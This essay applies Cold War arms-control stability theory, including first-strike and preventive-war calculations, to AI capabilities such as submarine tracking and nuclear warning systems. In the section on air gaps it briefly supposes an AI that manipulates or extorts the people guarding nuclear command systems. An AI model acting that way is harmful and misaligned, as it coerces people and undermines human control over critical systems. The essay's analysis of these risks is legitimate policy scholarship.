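# Classifying AI capabilities as stabilizing or destabilizing under arms control logic

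## How arms control theory judges weapons by the incentive to strike first

Arms control theorists call a weapon stabilizing if it gives rival states less reason to attack first, and destabilizing if it gives them more. The classification doesn't depend on how destructive the weapon is. On this view, a bomb that can only kill civilians may make war less likely, while an accurate missile aimed at a remote launch site may make it more likely. American strategists developed the idea between 1958 and 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each building forces that could destroy the other. Security writers have recently begun to apply the same test to artificial intelligence.

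### The advantage of going first

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, criticized many commentators for carelessly assuming that two nuclear arsenals would cancel each other out. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each would have roughly one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

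Deterrence therefore depends on the forces that would survive an enemy's first strike. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for such a force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A state whose forces can do all this has a second-strike capability, meaning that they can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

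The economist Thomas Schelling studied what happens when that capability is in doubt. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar (Schelling, 1980). Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and may shoot first to prevent it.

Schelling illustrated the problem with numbers. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war that both start at 0, and being surprised at −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so two governments that understand each other will hold back. Now add a known chance that each will attack anyway, through irrationality or error. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, and the rival means to hold back, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both still choose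 peace. If the chance is 0.8, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. In this model, the effect of mutual fear is abrupt rather than gradual. Fear doesn't change either side's choice until the chance of attack passes a threshold, beyond which both choose war. A larger reward for surprise would lower that threshold.

Enemies therefore have something to bargain over. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that also dates from 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that an advantage in striking first harms both sides even when both have it, because it makes war more likely. A state may benefit from giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack if its rival does the same. The two sides do not need to trust each other to do this, and Schelling thought open distrust might even help, since governments that pretend to trust each other find it hard to say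 what interests they share.

Schelling and Morton Halperin turned this into a program in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the US-Soviet talks, recounts that they called a balance stable when each side has stronger reasons to avoid starting a war than to start one, and when shocks and false alarms do not easily change that. Later writers distinguished crisis stability from arms-race stability. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to attack during a crisis for fear that the other side will attack first. An attack driven by that fear is called preemptive, while one driven by fear that a rival will be stronger later is called preventive. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to expand or speed up a program because a rival might gain an advantage. Together, the two make up strategic stability.

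### Submarines, multiple warheads and satellites

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling arranged weapons along a scale by how much incentive they create to strike first. At one end is a well-hidden, rather inaccurate missile with a very dirty warhead. It could devastate a country but could not hit protected missiles, so its owner gains nothing by firing early and can wait without losing anything. At the other end is a weapon that could not survive an attack, or that is useful only for destroying enemy weapons before they leave the ground. Its owner has to use it first or lose most of its value, and the enemy knows this. Schelling conceded that most real weapons fall in between.

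The missile submarine was near the stabilizing end of the range. If nobody can find it at sea, its crew can wait without losing the ability to fire, and an enemy cannot escape retaliation by striking first. Schelling concluded that the United States should want the Soviet Union to have such submarines too, because a Soviet government that feared losing its missiles might launch them in a crisis. He wrote that the US Navy had to search for ways to detect submarines because the Soviets would be searching, but that Americans should hope the problem had no solution.

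That verdict depended on technical facts that could change, such as concealment and accuracy. Schelling pointed out that a submarine might also prove unusually good at getting close to an enemy's coast undetected for a strike without warning. By the early 1980s, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, the American sea-based force was still hard to destroy but increasingly able to destroy Soviet missiles, so the submarines that protected the American deterrent also threatened the Soviet one.

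Arms control theory judged multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos to be destabilizing. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on its land-based missiles in 1970 and on its submarine missiles in 1971. The Soviet Union did the same in 1974 and 1979, respectively. A silo cannot move, and its protection has limits. Scientific American (1983) reported that the silos of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles were usually estimated to withstand a blast pressure of up to about 2,000 pounds per square inch.

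In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling supposes that one missile with one warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker facing 200 silos must then fire about 200 missiles to leave 100 standing. Against 800 silos, the attacker must fire about 2,400 to leave 100. In both cases the attacker uses more missiles than it destroys, and the ratio gets worse for the attacker as the forces grow. Schelling inferred that a treaty allowing many missiles could be safer than one allowing few.

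The result reverses if each missile carries ten warheads. Forty missiles then carry 400 warheads, enough to aim two at each of 200 silos, and on average only 50 silos survive. The attacker uses 40 missiles to destroy 150, along with their 1,500 warheads. Such missiles seriously threaten the other side's silos and are also valuable targets in their own silos, so both governments have a reason to fire before their own missiles are destroyed.

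American and Soviet officials eventually accepted this reasoning, at least in official documents. *Artful Compromise on Missiles*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a presidential commission recommended immediate design work on a small, single-warhead missile in 1983. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, the two governments agreed that their next talks would emphasize removing incentives to strike first, putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and giving priority to forces that could survive an attack.

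Reconnaissance satellites are harder to classify. They can show a government that its rival is not preparing an attack, and a rival that knows it is being watched has less hope of achieving surprise. But they can also show an attacker where to aim. Schelling wrote that whether to ban or encourage such satellites depended on which use would predominate, and he warned that the answer might change over time.

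The Berlin crisis of 1961 illustrates the difficulty. The CIA's *Satellite Reconnaissance Activities in Connection with the Berlin Crisis* (1961), a memorandum of 8 September, accompanied a paper on the subject meant for McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. That month American intelligence cut its estimate of operational Soviet intercontinental missiles from between 140 and 200 to between 10 and 25, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Satellite photographs were only one source for such estimates. Whatever its sources, a low count meant that the United States had less to fear from a Soviet attack and fewer targets to hit if it struck first. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, proposed that same month that the government draw up plans for a limited first strike on the few Soviet missiles. Kaysen acknowledged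 the risks and uncertainties but thought the president should have the option.

How much harm a satellite does depends on the weapons states have. Once missiles are accurate enough to destroy any target that can be located, a state has to protect its forces by moving and hiding them, so observation becomes a threat. Schelling gave the example of a storm that had once grounded a very large share of America's B-36 bombers. It does little harm if an enemy knows that such things happen, but it is more dangerous if the enemy can see that the bombers are grounded today. Yet arms control also needs observation, since no government will limit its forces without some means of checking on the other side. The 1990 statement relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, together with inspections on the ground. Satellites can therefore be stabilizing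 or destabilizing depending on how they are used, and a ban would remove both uses.

### Objections to the theory

The test rests on a view of how wars begin that Jervis described in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He observed that the early theorists treated the two sides as interchangeable and looked mainly at wars that neither wanted. The First World War is the usual example, though historians dispute it. The Second World War fits poorly because British conciliation failed to stop an aggressive state. Helping a rival like Hitler's Germany to protect its forces looks like a mistake.

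A related objection is that if both superpowers are certain to suffer retaliation, an American threat to start a nuclear war in defense of Western Europe may not be believed, and the Soviet Union may feel freer to attack there with conventional forces. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Jervis thought the argument too simple, since nobody can be sure that a small war will stay small. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 aircraft shot down against Moscow's wishes, which helped persuade Kennedy that the crisis could not safely continue. Fear of that kind of accident can protect an ally even when a deliberate nuclear attack would be suicidal. Jervis also noticed that the theory had left out how a state expects to fare if peace holds. A government that expects to be much worse off in ten years may not want to wait, even if its own forces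 are perfectly safe.

Governments also apply the test more readily to their rivals than to themselves. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24 percent on land-based missiles and 50 percent on submarines. American officials called the large Soviet land-based missiles the main danger to stability and said much less about their own increasingly accurate weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on those American weapons and on missile defenses that might weaken Soviet retaliation. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the American view of stability prevailed in the 1991 START treaty and helped to secure American military superiority.

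Even the origin of the concept is disputed. Arbatov's *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability* (2023) gives a Russian account that dates it to the START negotiations of the late 1980s, not to the American books of 1960 and 1961. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) traces the treaties of the 1960s partly to another motive, the superpowers' shared wish to keep West Germany and other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Cameron also recalls Schelling's complaint in 1985 that negotiators were counting weapons and neglecting features such as accuracy, readiness and the number of warheads per target. These points don't refute the test, but they do mean that a verdict deserves more confidence when the analyst has applied it to both sides' weapons.

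### Why writers applied the test to AI

Military adoption of AI and the race to develop it brought AI into this literature. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to build AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, which could leave leaders less time for judgment in a crisis. He also cited a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they might be close to automating AI research, that is, using AI systems to design and improve AI systems. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes how each power's pursuit of military AI feeds the others' fear of falling behind. Arms control theorists earlier had the same two worries about missiles, haste in a crisis and fear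 of a rival's lead.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and datacenters that developers use to train and run them. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. They are stored as files, so a thief who copies them and has enough compute can run the model without paying to train it.

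Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "Superintelligence" means one that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed threshold. Writers on strategy often use them for the stage at which AI might give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Whether any AI system could provide that advantage is uncertain, but a government might still act against a rival it believed was about to build such a system.

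## Turning the test into questions that can be asked of an AI capability

A government that attacks because it fears what a rival's AI will do in two years calculates differently from one that attacks because it expects missiles within the hour. Both calculations are simple, and writing them down helps show which facts about a new capability matter.

American analysts tried this early. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret study, used a mathematical model to judge safeguards against surprise attack. Around 1960, the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg simplified the problem further in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He gave each superpower two options, to strike or to wait, and assigned a value to each combination of choices. He argued that much of the importance of a new weapon, a change of base or a protective measure lay in its effect on those few values.

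### Preemption: attacking for fear of an imminent attack

A simplified version needs three values. Let W be what continued peace is worth to a state, F what striking first is worth, and S what suffering the rival's first strike is worth. Let p be the state's belief, expressed as a probability, that the rival will strike. If the state strikes, it gets F. If it waits, it gets W when the rival holds back and S when the rival attacks, which averages (1 − p)W + pS. Striking looks better than waiting when

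p > (W − F) / (W − S)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold.

Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −40 and suffering a first strike at −100. It will strike if it puts the chance of attack above a threshold of 40/100, or 0.4, so it will wait at 30 percent and strike at 50 percent.

If the state acquires a weapon that destroys more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so that it would lose only 10 by striking first, the threshold drops to 0.1, and a mild suspicion is enough to start a war. If the state instead spends its money on protecting its own forces and people, so that it would lose 50 rather than 100 by suffering a first strike, the threshold rises to 0.8. If a war would be equally ruinous whoever began it, F equals S, the threshold is 1, and no amount of fear makes striking first worthwhile.

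The rival makes the same calculation, and a weapon that lowers one state's loss from going first (F) usually raises the other's loss from going second (S). If the rival's S grows from 100 to 160 while its F stays at 40, its threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Each government can also see that the other now has more reason to strike, so p rises on both sides while the thresholds fall.

The formula simplifies by giving a first strike the same value whether or not the rival is attacking at the same time. Ellsberg kept a separate value for the case in which both strike. If that value is −70 in the original example, the threshold is about 0.57 instead of 0.4.

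### Kent and Thaler's index

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked on this problem at RAND in the 1980s, thought that leaders in a crisis would compare striking first with waiting and perhaps striking second. He disliked the usual American measure of deterrence, which compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by doing nothing. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) worked through Kent's comparison, and Kent and David Thaler turned it into an index a year later in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

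Kent gives the exact form in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The cost of a war to one side is the share of its own population, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys, plus 0.3 times the share of the rival's that survives. If both sides lose 70 percent, each bears a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. Call a side's cost C1 when it strikes first and C2 when it strikes second. The index is

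(C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union)

It equals 1 when neither side can reduce its costs by going first, and 0 when either side could avoid all costs by going first.

If peace is worth 0, then C1 and C2 are F and S without the minus signs, and each ratio is that side's strike threshold. The index is therefore the product of the two thresholds. Two states that both face the original numbers score 0.16. If both acquire the better weapon and going second remains as bad as before, they score 0.01. If both protect themselves instead, they score 0.64. Because the index doesn't include the probability p, it measures how much fear of attack the two states can tolerate before striking first, but not how afraid they are.

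Kent found that the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s scored fairly well on this index, because each side could retaliate heavily after the worst attack the other could make. He also found that a treaty could lower the index if it cut the number of missile submarines without raising the share at sea. Putting forces on alert in a crisis could raise the index, because alert forces are harder to destroy, although most people think of an alert as a step toward war.

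Both views of alerts can be right, because an alert raises the threshold but may also convince the rival that an attack is coming. Kent separated first-strike stability, which depends only on the forces, from the wider problem of stress, bad information and misread intentions in a crisis. He didn't believe anyone could quantify the wider problem.

Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that analysts gave too much weight to the forces. He expected a leader in an extreme crisis to act more from desperation and fatalism than from calculation. Such a leader might believe that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first. In the formula, that belief pushes p close to 1, above nearly any threshold that careful basing could provide. Davis also wanted analysts to consider the risk over many decades,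 because small risks accumulate. If 70 separate crises each carried a 1 percent chance of a first strike, the chance of at least one strike would be about even. He also complained that people tended to call the weapons they liked stabilizing and the ones they disliked destabilizing, without a clear idea of what either word meant.

Chrzanowski (1991), who ran such models, wrote in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* that their main lesson was the rather obvious one that forces should be able to survive an attack. He valued the models more for exposing assumptions than for their results. It seems right to treat the inequality the same way. Nobody knows the values of F and S for a real government, but an analyst can often tell whether a new capability would raise or lower them.

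### Prevention: attacking for fear of a stronger rival

A state may also attack a rival that has no plans to attack it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He notes that preemptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually isn't.

Preventive attack needs its own inequality. Let q be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if left alone, and L the loss to the state if that happens. Waiting then has an expected cost of q × L. Let r be the chance that an attack stops the rival from gaining the advantage, and K the cost of attacking, including the retaliation that follows. Attacking removes a share r of the expected loss and adds K, so it looks worthwhile when

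r · q · L > K

With r at 0.5, L at 100 and K at 30, the state attacks if it believes that q is above 0.6. A rival can raise that threshold without slowing its own program by spreading its work over more sites. If this cuts r to 0.25, the threshold becomes 1.2, which no probability can reach, so the attack is never worthwhile. But when K is low, even an attack that will probably fail can be worthwhile. An intrusion with only a 5 percent chance of success and a K of 1 looks worthwhile once q passes 0.2. Mueller makes this point about AI in particular, because some ways of attacking an AI program need very little investment and might never be traced to the attacker.

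Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into three groups, each of which acts on a different term of the inequality. Hardening, concealing and duplicating facilities reduce r. Threats of retaliation raise K if the attacker expects to be identified. Reassurance, such as sharing technology or being open about its development, reduces L by making a rival's success less frightening. These methods can conflict, because openness that reassures a rival may also reveal where to strike.

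The inequality makes an attack look more attractive than it is, because it treats a failed attack as leaving the rival's program unchanged. A government that has survived a sabotage attempt may well speed up its work and protect it better. An attack may also destroy its target but only delay the program, so r has to be the chance of preventing the advantage, which is lower than the chance of destroying the target.

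### Why the Cold War test looks at one danger and AI debates at the other

By the time Schelling and Halperin wrote, neither superpower could realistically stop the other from having a nuclear arsenal. The remaining danger was a first strike in a crisis. The preemption inequality describes that danger well, and most of the classic verdicts on submarines and multiple-warhead missiles follow from it.

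Worries about frontier AI mostly concern an advantage that no state yet has. A datacenter's owner can't fire it to avoid losing it, as it could a missile in a silo, so the time pressure falls on the rival, which may believe it has to act before a program succeeds and becomes too powerful to stop. Mueller therefore treats preventive attack as the path to war most closely tied to the AI race, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash wrote a separate RAND paper on it in 2025. Mueller doesn't assume that a government would attack. He suggests that China's leaders might be content to follow American developers closely and steal or copy what they produce. In that case, an attack would only damage something they hoped to use.

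One danger can lead to the other. A state that expects sabotage of its datacenters has a reason to preempt it by attacking the saboteur's forces. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, warns that a government might feel compelled to strike if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. The government's motive would be preventive while the rival was still building the means to do so, and preemptive once the rival seemed ready to use them. Some AI capabilities also affect the preemption inequality directly, especially those that might help find or disable nuclear forces.

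### Four distinctions that can change a verdict

The way a state deploys a capability may matter more than the capability itself. In Kent's calculations, a missile submarine was among the best targets an attacker could choose when it was in port and among the worst when it was on patrol. Kent and colleagues concluded that the types and basing of forces affected stability more than their total numbers. The same may hold for AI. Two countries could train equally capable models, one at a single enormous site and the other at a dozen smaller ones, and only the single site would give a rival much chance of ending the program with one attack. But dispersal usually reduces efficiency, and a company in a hurry may not want to accept that.

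The effect of a capability also depends on whether one side has it or both do. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon considers AI that can break into military networks. If both sides had it, neither could be sure that its own systems would work when needed. Fearon thinks this might mildly favor peace, because starting any complicated operation would be riskier. If only one side could remove every intruder from its networks and also disable its enemy's communications, it might gain a large advantage in a conventional attack, at least for a while.

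Equal possession doesn't guarantee equal effects, though. In his RAND memoir, Kent describes a hypothetical case in which each superpower has a defense able to stop 3,800 warheads. These identical defenses give the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first and the United States none. The Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads accurate enough to use against silos, so 1,200 would get through in a first strike. The United States would have 3,800 warheads left to retaliate with, and the Soviet defense would stop them all. An American first strike could use only 1,500 warheads that accurate, and none would get through. The Soviet Union would then fire 7,000 warheads in reply, and 3,200 would arrive.

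A capability can be more dangerous while states are acquiring it than after they have it. Missile defense is again the clearest example. Kent's index was fairly high when neither side had defenses, and high again when both had nearly complete ones. It fell in between, when the United States could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,000 to 5,000. Defenses of that size couldn't stop a full attack but might stop the weakened retaliation of an enemy that had already been hit. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, added that both sides would need to keep effective bombers if they tried to move from no defenses to nearly complete ones, because missile defenses don't work against bombers.

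Sarah Kreps, the first author of the 2025 collection, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence. She argues that most of the danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before it arrives, when governments don't know how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, but a race gives participants reasons to hide what they are doing. The collection's editors raise the same doubt.

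Finally, what a capability does may differ from what leaders believe it does. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would be unlikely to give a state high confidence in a disarming strike against well-deployed nuclear forces. He may be right, but p and q are beliefs, and a frightened government will use its own estimates. Mueller concludes that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress or its consequences. He advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what its AI will do for it militarily. He also concedes that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

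Governments may not agree on what they are trying to deter, or how. Zatsepina points out that the Russian defense ministry's definition of strategic deterrence covers a coordinated set of forceful and non-forceful measures, which Russia pursues in peacetime as well as in war. Western writers tend to use the term more narrowly. An AI system that one government regards as a precaution could therefore look like part of a coercion campaign to another. An engineer's assessment of a capability is thus only part of a verdict on it, though the technical facts still matter because evidence does change minds, if slowly.

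### Offense, defense and telling them apart

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines why states that want only to be safe so often frighten one another. The steps a state takes to protect itself usually make other states less secure, and those states respond in kind. Jervis argued that the strength of this security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether an outsider can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense.

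Jervis meant two things by an advantage for attack. The first is that a state must spend more than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offense. This weakens arms-race stability, because both states are likely to keep building. The second is that the forces states already have do better by attacking than by waiting. This weakens crisis stability, because each state has a reason to strike first. Combining the balance between attack and defense with distinguishability gives four situations.

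| | Outsiders can tell attack from defense | Outsiders cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Aggression may pay, but an aggressor's preparations give some warning | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states prepare to attack, and they alarm each other |
| **Defense has the advantage** | The safest case: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone | Arming causes some alarm, but states can still become reasonably secure |

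Neither condition is settled for AI. Fearon guesses that advanced AI would favor the defender on a conventional battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better targeting would make them easier to hit. That reasoning doesn't carry over to software or biological attacks, which don't require crossing open ground. Distinguishability looks like the harder problem. The same model, running on the same chips, may be used to write accounting software and to find vulnerabilities in a foreign network, which is one reason Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the 2025 collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

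An analyst can therefore put the following questions to any AI capability:

1. Does it make striking first less costly, or suffering a first strike more costly, for either side?
2. Does it give either side more reason to expect an attack?
3. Could it give one state a decisive advantage, and how likely do its rivals think that is?
4. Could a rival stop it by attacking, and what would the attack cost?
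5. Does the answer change with the way a state deploys it, or when both sides have it?
6. Is the time of acquiring it more dangerous than the time afterwards?
7. Does it favor attack or defense, and can an outsider tell which use a state intends?

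## AI that finds nuclear forces or helps decide their use

The case for calling missile submarines stabilizing depends on nobody being able to find them. AI might make them easier to find, because finding a submarine largely means picking a faint signal out of noise, which machine learning often does well. Similar systems could look for missiles carried on trucks. A disarming strike destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can fire them. If AI made such a strike possible, the victim would lose its second-strike capability, and the attacker would risk much less by striking first.

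### What a disarming strike would need

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists the tasks an attacker would have to accomplish at the same time. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to bring several of these tasks within reach by the mid-2030s.

An attacker must first detect the weapons. Silos are easy to find because they never move, while submarines are the hardest. Radar satellites can sometimes pick up the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites carrying lasers might detect even a stationary one at depths of up to 200 meters, though only in clear weather. AI could combine readings from many such sensors into one picture, which engineers call sensor fusion.

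The attacker must then track what it finds. A submarine moving at ten knots could be anywhere within about 1,000 square kilometers an hour after a satellite spots it. Pimpale therefore relies on underwater drones to follow each submarine, and he expects AI to help them operate on their own, which they now do poorly. On land, the radar satellites would look for truck-mounted launchers. China and Russia have these and can scatter them in a crisis, while the United States, Britain and France have none, so this use of AI threatens China and Russia more than the other three.

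The attacker must also hit everything within minutes, because many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, which means firing back when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. A submarine missile on a low trajectory can cover 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, which leaves little time to fire back. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system, but he thinks AI that finds software flaws could delay its warnings or make its operators distrust them.

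Finally, missile defenses would have to stop whatever survived the strike. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The better the defenses were, the less thorough the strike would have to be.

Pimpale adds a political condition, that leaders must be willing to use nuclear weapons at all. Cold War missiles were inaccurate and carried large warheads, so fallout from even a perfect strike on Soviet or American forces would have killed tens of millions of people. Missiles accurate to a few meters could use much smaller warheads, and he puts the possible death toll in the tens of thousands. By the logic of arms control, that makes them more dangerous, since Schelling's ideal stabilizing weapon was dirty and inaccurate.

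### Whether AI could make it affordable

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented such strikes. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the missile's owner wins any spending race. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork for only one side, that side's interceptors might cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would shift the advantage to the attacker.

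His evidence comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on producing what they sell.

These figures alone don't support the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts. If AI made all the research and administration free, spending would fall to between a half and a third of its present level. A tenfold cut also requires much cheaper production, which he thinks is possible because engineering accounts for much of the price of components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But even a tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.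 Getting it to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. The prices are only illustrations, but they suggest that AI could erode the attacker's cost advantage well before reversing it.

### Fearon's and Geist's objections

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would succeed, mainly because so many things would have to go right. If a state has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 percent. Raising that to 90 percent requires 99.9 percent reliability against every launcher. Even a few surviving launchers may be enough to deter an attack. Fearon points to North Korea, whose small arsenal protects it from invasion by countries with many times its wealth and population.

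The attacker also couldn't know its real chances of success. It could rehearse parts of the operation, for example by following submarines in peacetime, but rehearsing the whole would require attacking the rival's forces. A simulation would rest on assumptions that nobody had tested in a war. One wrong assumption, say about how the rival camouflages its launchers, might leave dozens of them intact. Fearon thinks better AI wouldn't solve this, since it would be hard to tell whether its forecasts were more accurate or simply misleading.

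The defender can make the problem harder with decoys. If it mixes its 100 launchers with 900 decoys that sensors can't tell apart from them, an attacker able to hit 500 targets will on average leave 50 launchers standing. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 work Fearon cites, argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. For example, if two satellite pictures taken an hour apart each show ten identical trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one with those in the other. With 20 trucks there are more than two quintillion. Results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and tracking software already works with approximations, but these are less useful to an attacker that must hit every launcher.

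Fearon also relies on randomization. If a commander chooses among several plans by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because the information it would need doesn't exist yet or isn't available to it. A submarine captain could choose a route in the same way. This wouldn't stop a drone that was already following the submarine, because the drone could observe the route without having to predict it.

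Fearon recommends protecting against cyberattack with air gaps, which keep critical computers physically separate from outside networks. For the parts of a nuclear command system that have to use radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. He also argues that an attacker could disable a rival's communications only temporarily, and so would still have to destroy the weapons. An air gap doesn't protect against the people who work behind it, though. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or extort them, except that nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems.

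If all this failed, a state could deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself. Fearon mentions hiding weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the rival's own territory, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. One of his colleagues suggested moving missile submarines to large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where enemy navies could not reach them.

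Some of these remedies would survive a first strike but create other dangers. A state that found a foreign nuclear device in one of its ports would probably see it as preparation for an attack. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could carry their own risks.

Fearon and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether hiding will stay cheaper than finding. Pimpale assumes that the weaker side can't afford to keep up. That seems more plausible for expensive submarines than for decoys, which can be very cheap. His projects would also take years to build, and a rival could watch much of the work, since nobody can hide tens of thousands of objects in orbit. Fearon's case is therefore stronger for a large, dispersed arsenal whose owner is paying attention than for a country with a handful of submarines or a government that adapts slowly. Fearon also expects the speed of adaptation to depend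 on politics and organization.

### The fear of a strike that nobody can carry out

Even if Fearon is right, AI could make a crisis more dangerous. His argument shows why a government would be unlikely to plan a disarming strike in peacetime. But in a crisis, a leader who fears an attack may prefer even a partial success to waiting, so AI that only improved a first strike's odds of success would still make that leader more willing to strike. Fearon accepts that such mutual fear is a more likely danger than a premeditated attack, and that nobody can rule it out.

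Governments can react to this capability before it exists. Pimpale expects nuclear powers that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions, rely more on launch on warning and threaten one another's satellites. Russia reacted in a similar way to American missile defenses before they could stop its missiles. According to Fearon, its worries about those defenses, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, appear to have encouraged the development of Poseidon.

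A government that could track a rival's submarines would keep quiet about it, because the rival would otherwise change how it operated them. The rival therefore can't infer anything from silence. A government without the capability can't easily reassure its rival by proving this, and may not want to.

The rival has to choose a response without knowing whether the threat is real. If the threat turns out to be imaginary, a rival that sent more submarines to sea, built decoys and improved its air gaps has mostly wasted money, but one that moved to launch on warning has accepted a permanent risk of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, in return for protection against an attack that was never possible. An exaggerated fear of AI that finds weapons thus makes the quality of warning systems more important, and governments are interested in using AI in those systems too.

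### AI in warning, advice and command

AI in a warning system could be stabilizing. It might compare radar and satellite data and identify an apparent missile as a satellite launch or a sensor error. If it did this quickly, leaders would have more time to think. AI might also keep communications working during an attack, for example by rerouting messages around damaged links. A leader who is confident that an order to retaliate will still get through can wait, and has less reason to give officers advance authority to fire. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, expects very advanced AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between governments.

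Reducing false alarms would be an improvement, but it would make each remaining one more convincing. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 on a given day, and the warning system always detects one. If the system also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, so officers have good reason to doubt it. If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 100,000, about half of all alarms are real. A government that would strike if it saw at least a 40% chance that an attack was real would wait after an alarm from the first system but fire after one from the second. The better system gives a false alarm about once in 270 years instead of once in three, but that alarm might start a war.

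Governments don't act on a single alarm, and they also consider whether an attack makes political sense. A more accurate AI warning system is safer only if officials keep demanding independent confirmation. They would also have trouble knowing how accurate it was. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test the system on exercises and simulations.

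Daryl Kimball's September 2026 essay for the Arms Control Association makes the case against such AI. Armed forces want AI to process more information more quickly, which the Pentagon says gives them a "decision advantage". That advantage is relative, so if both sides analyze information in half the time and act sooner as a result, neither is ahead and both have less time to discover a mistake.

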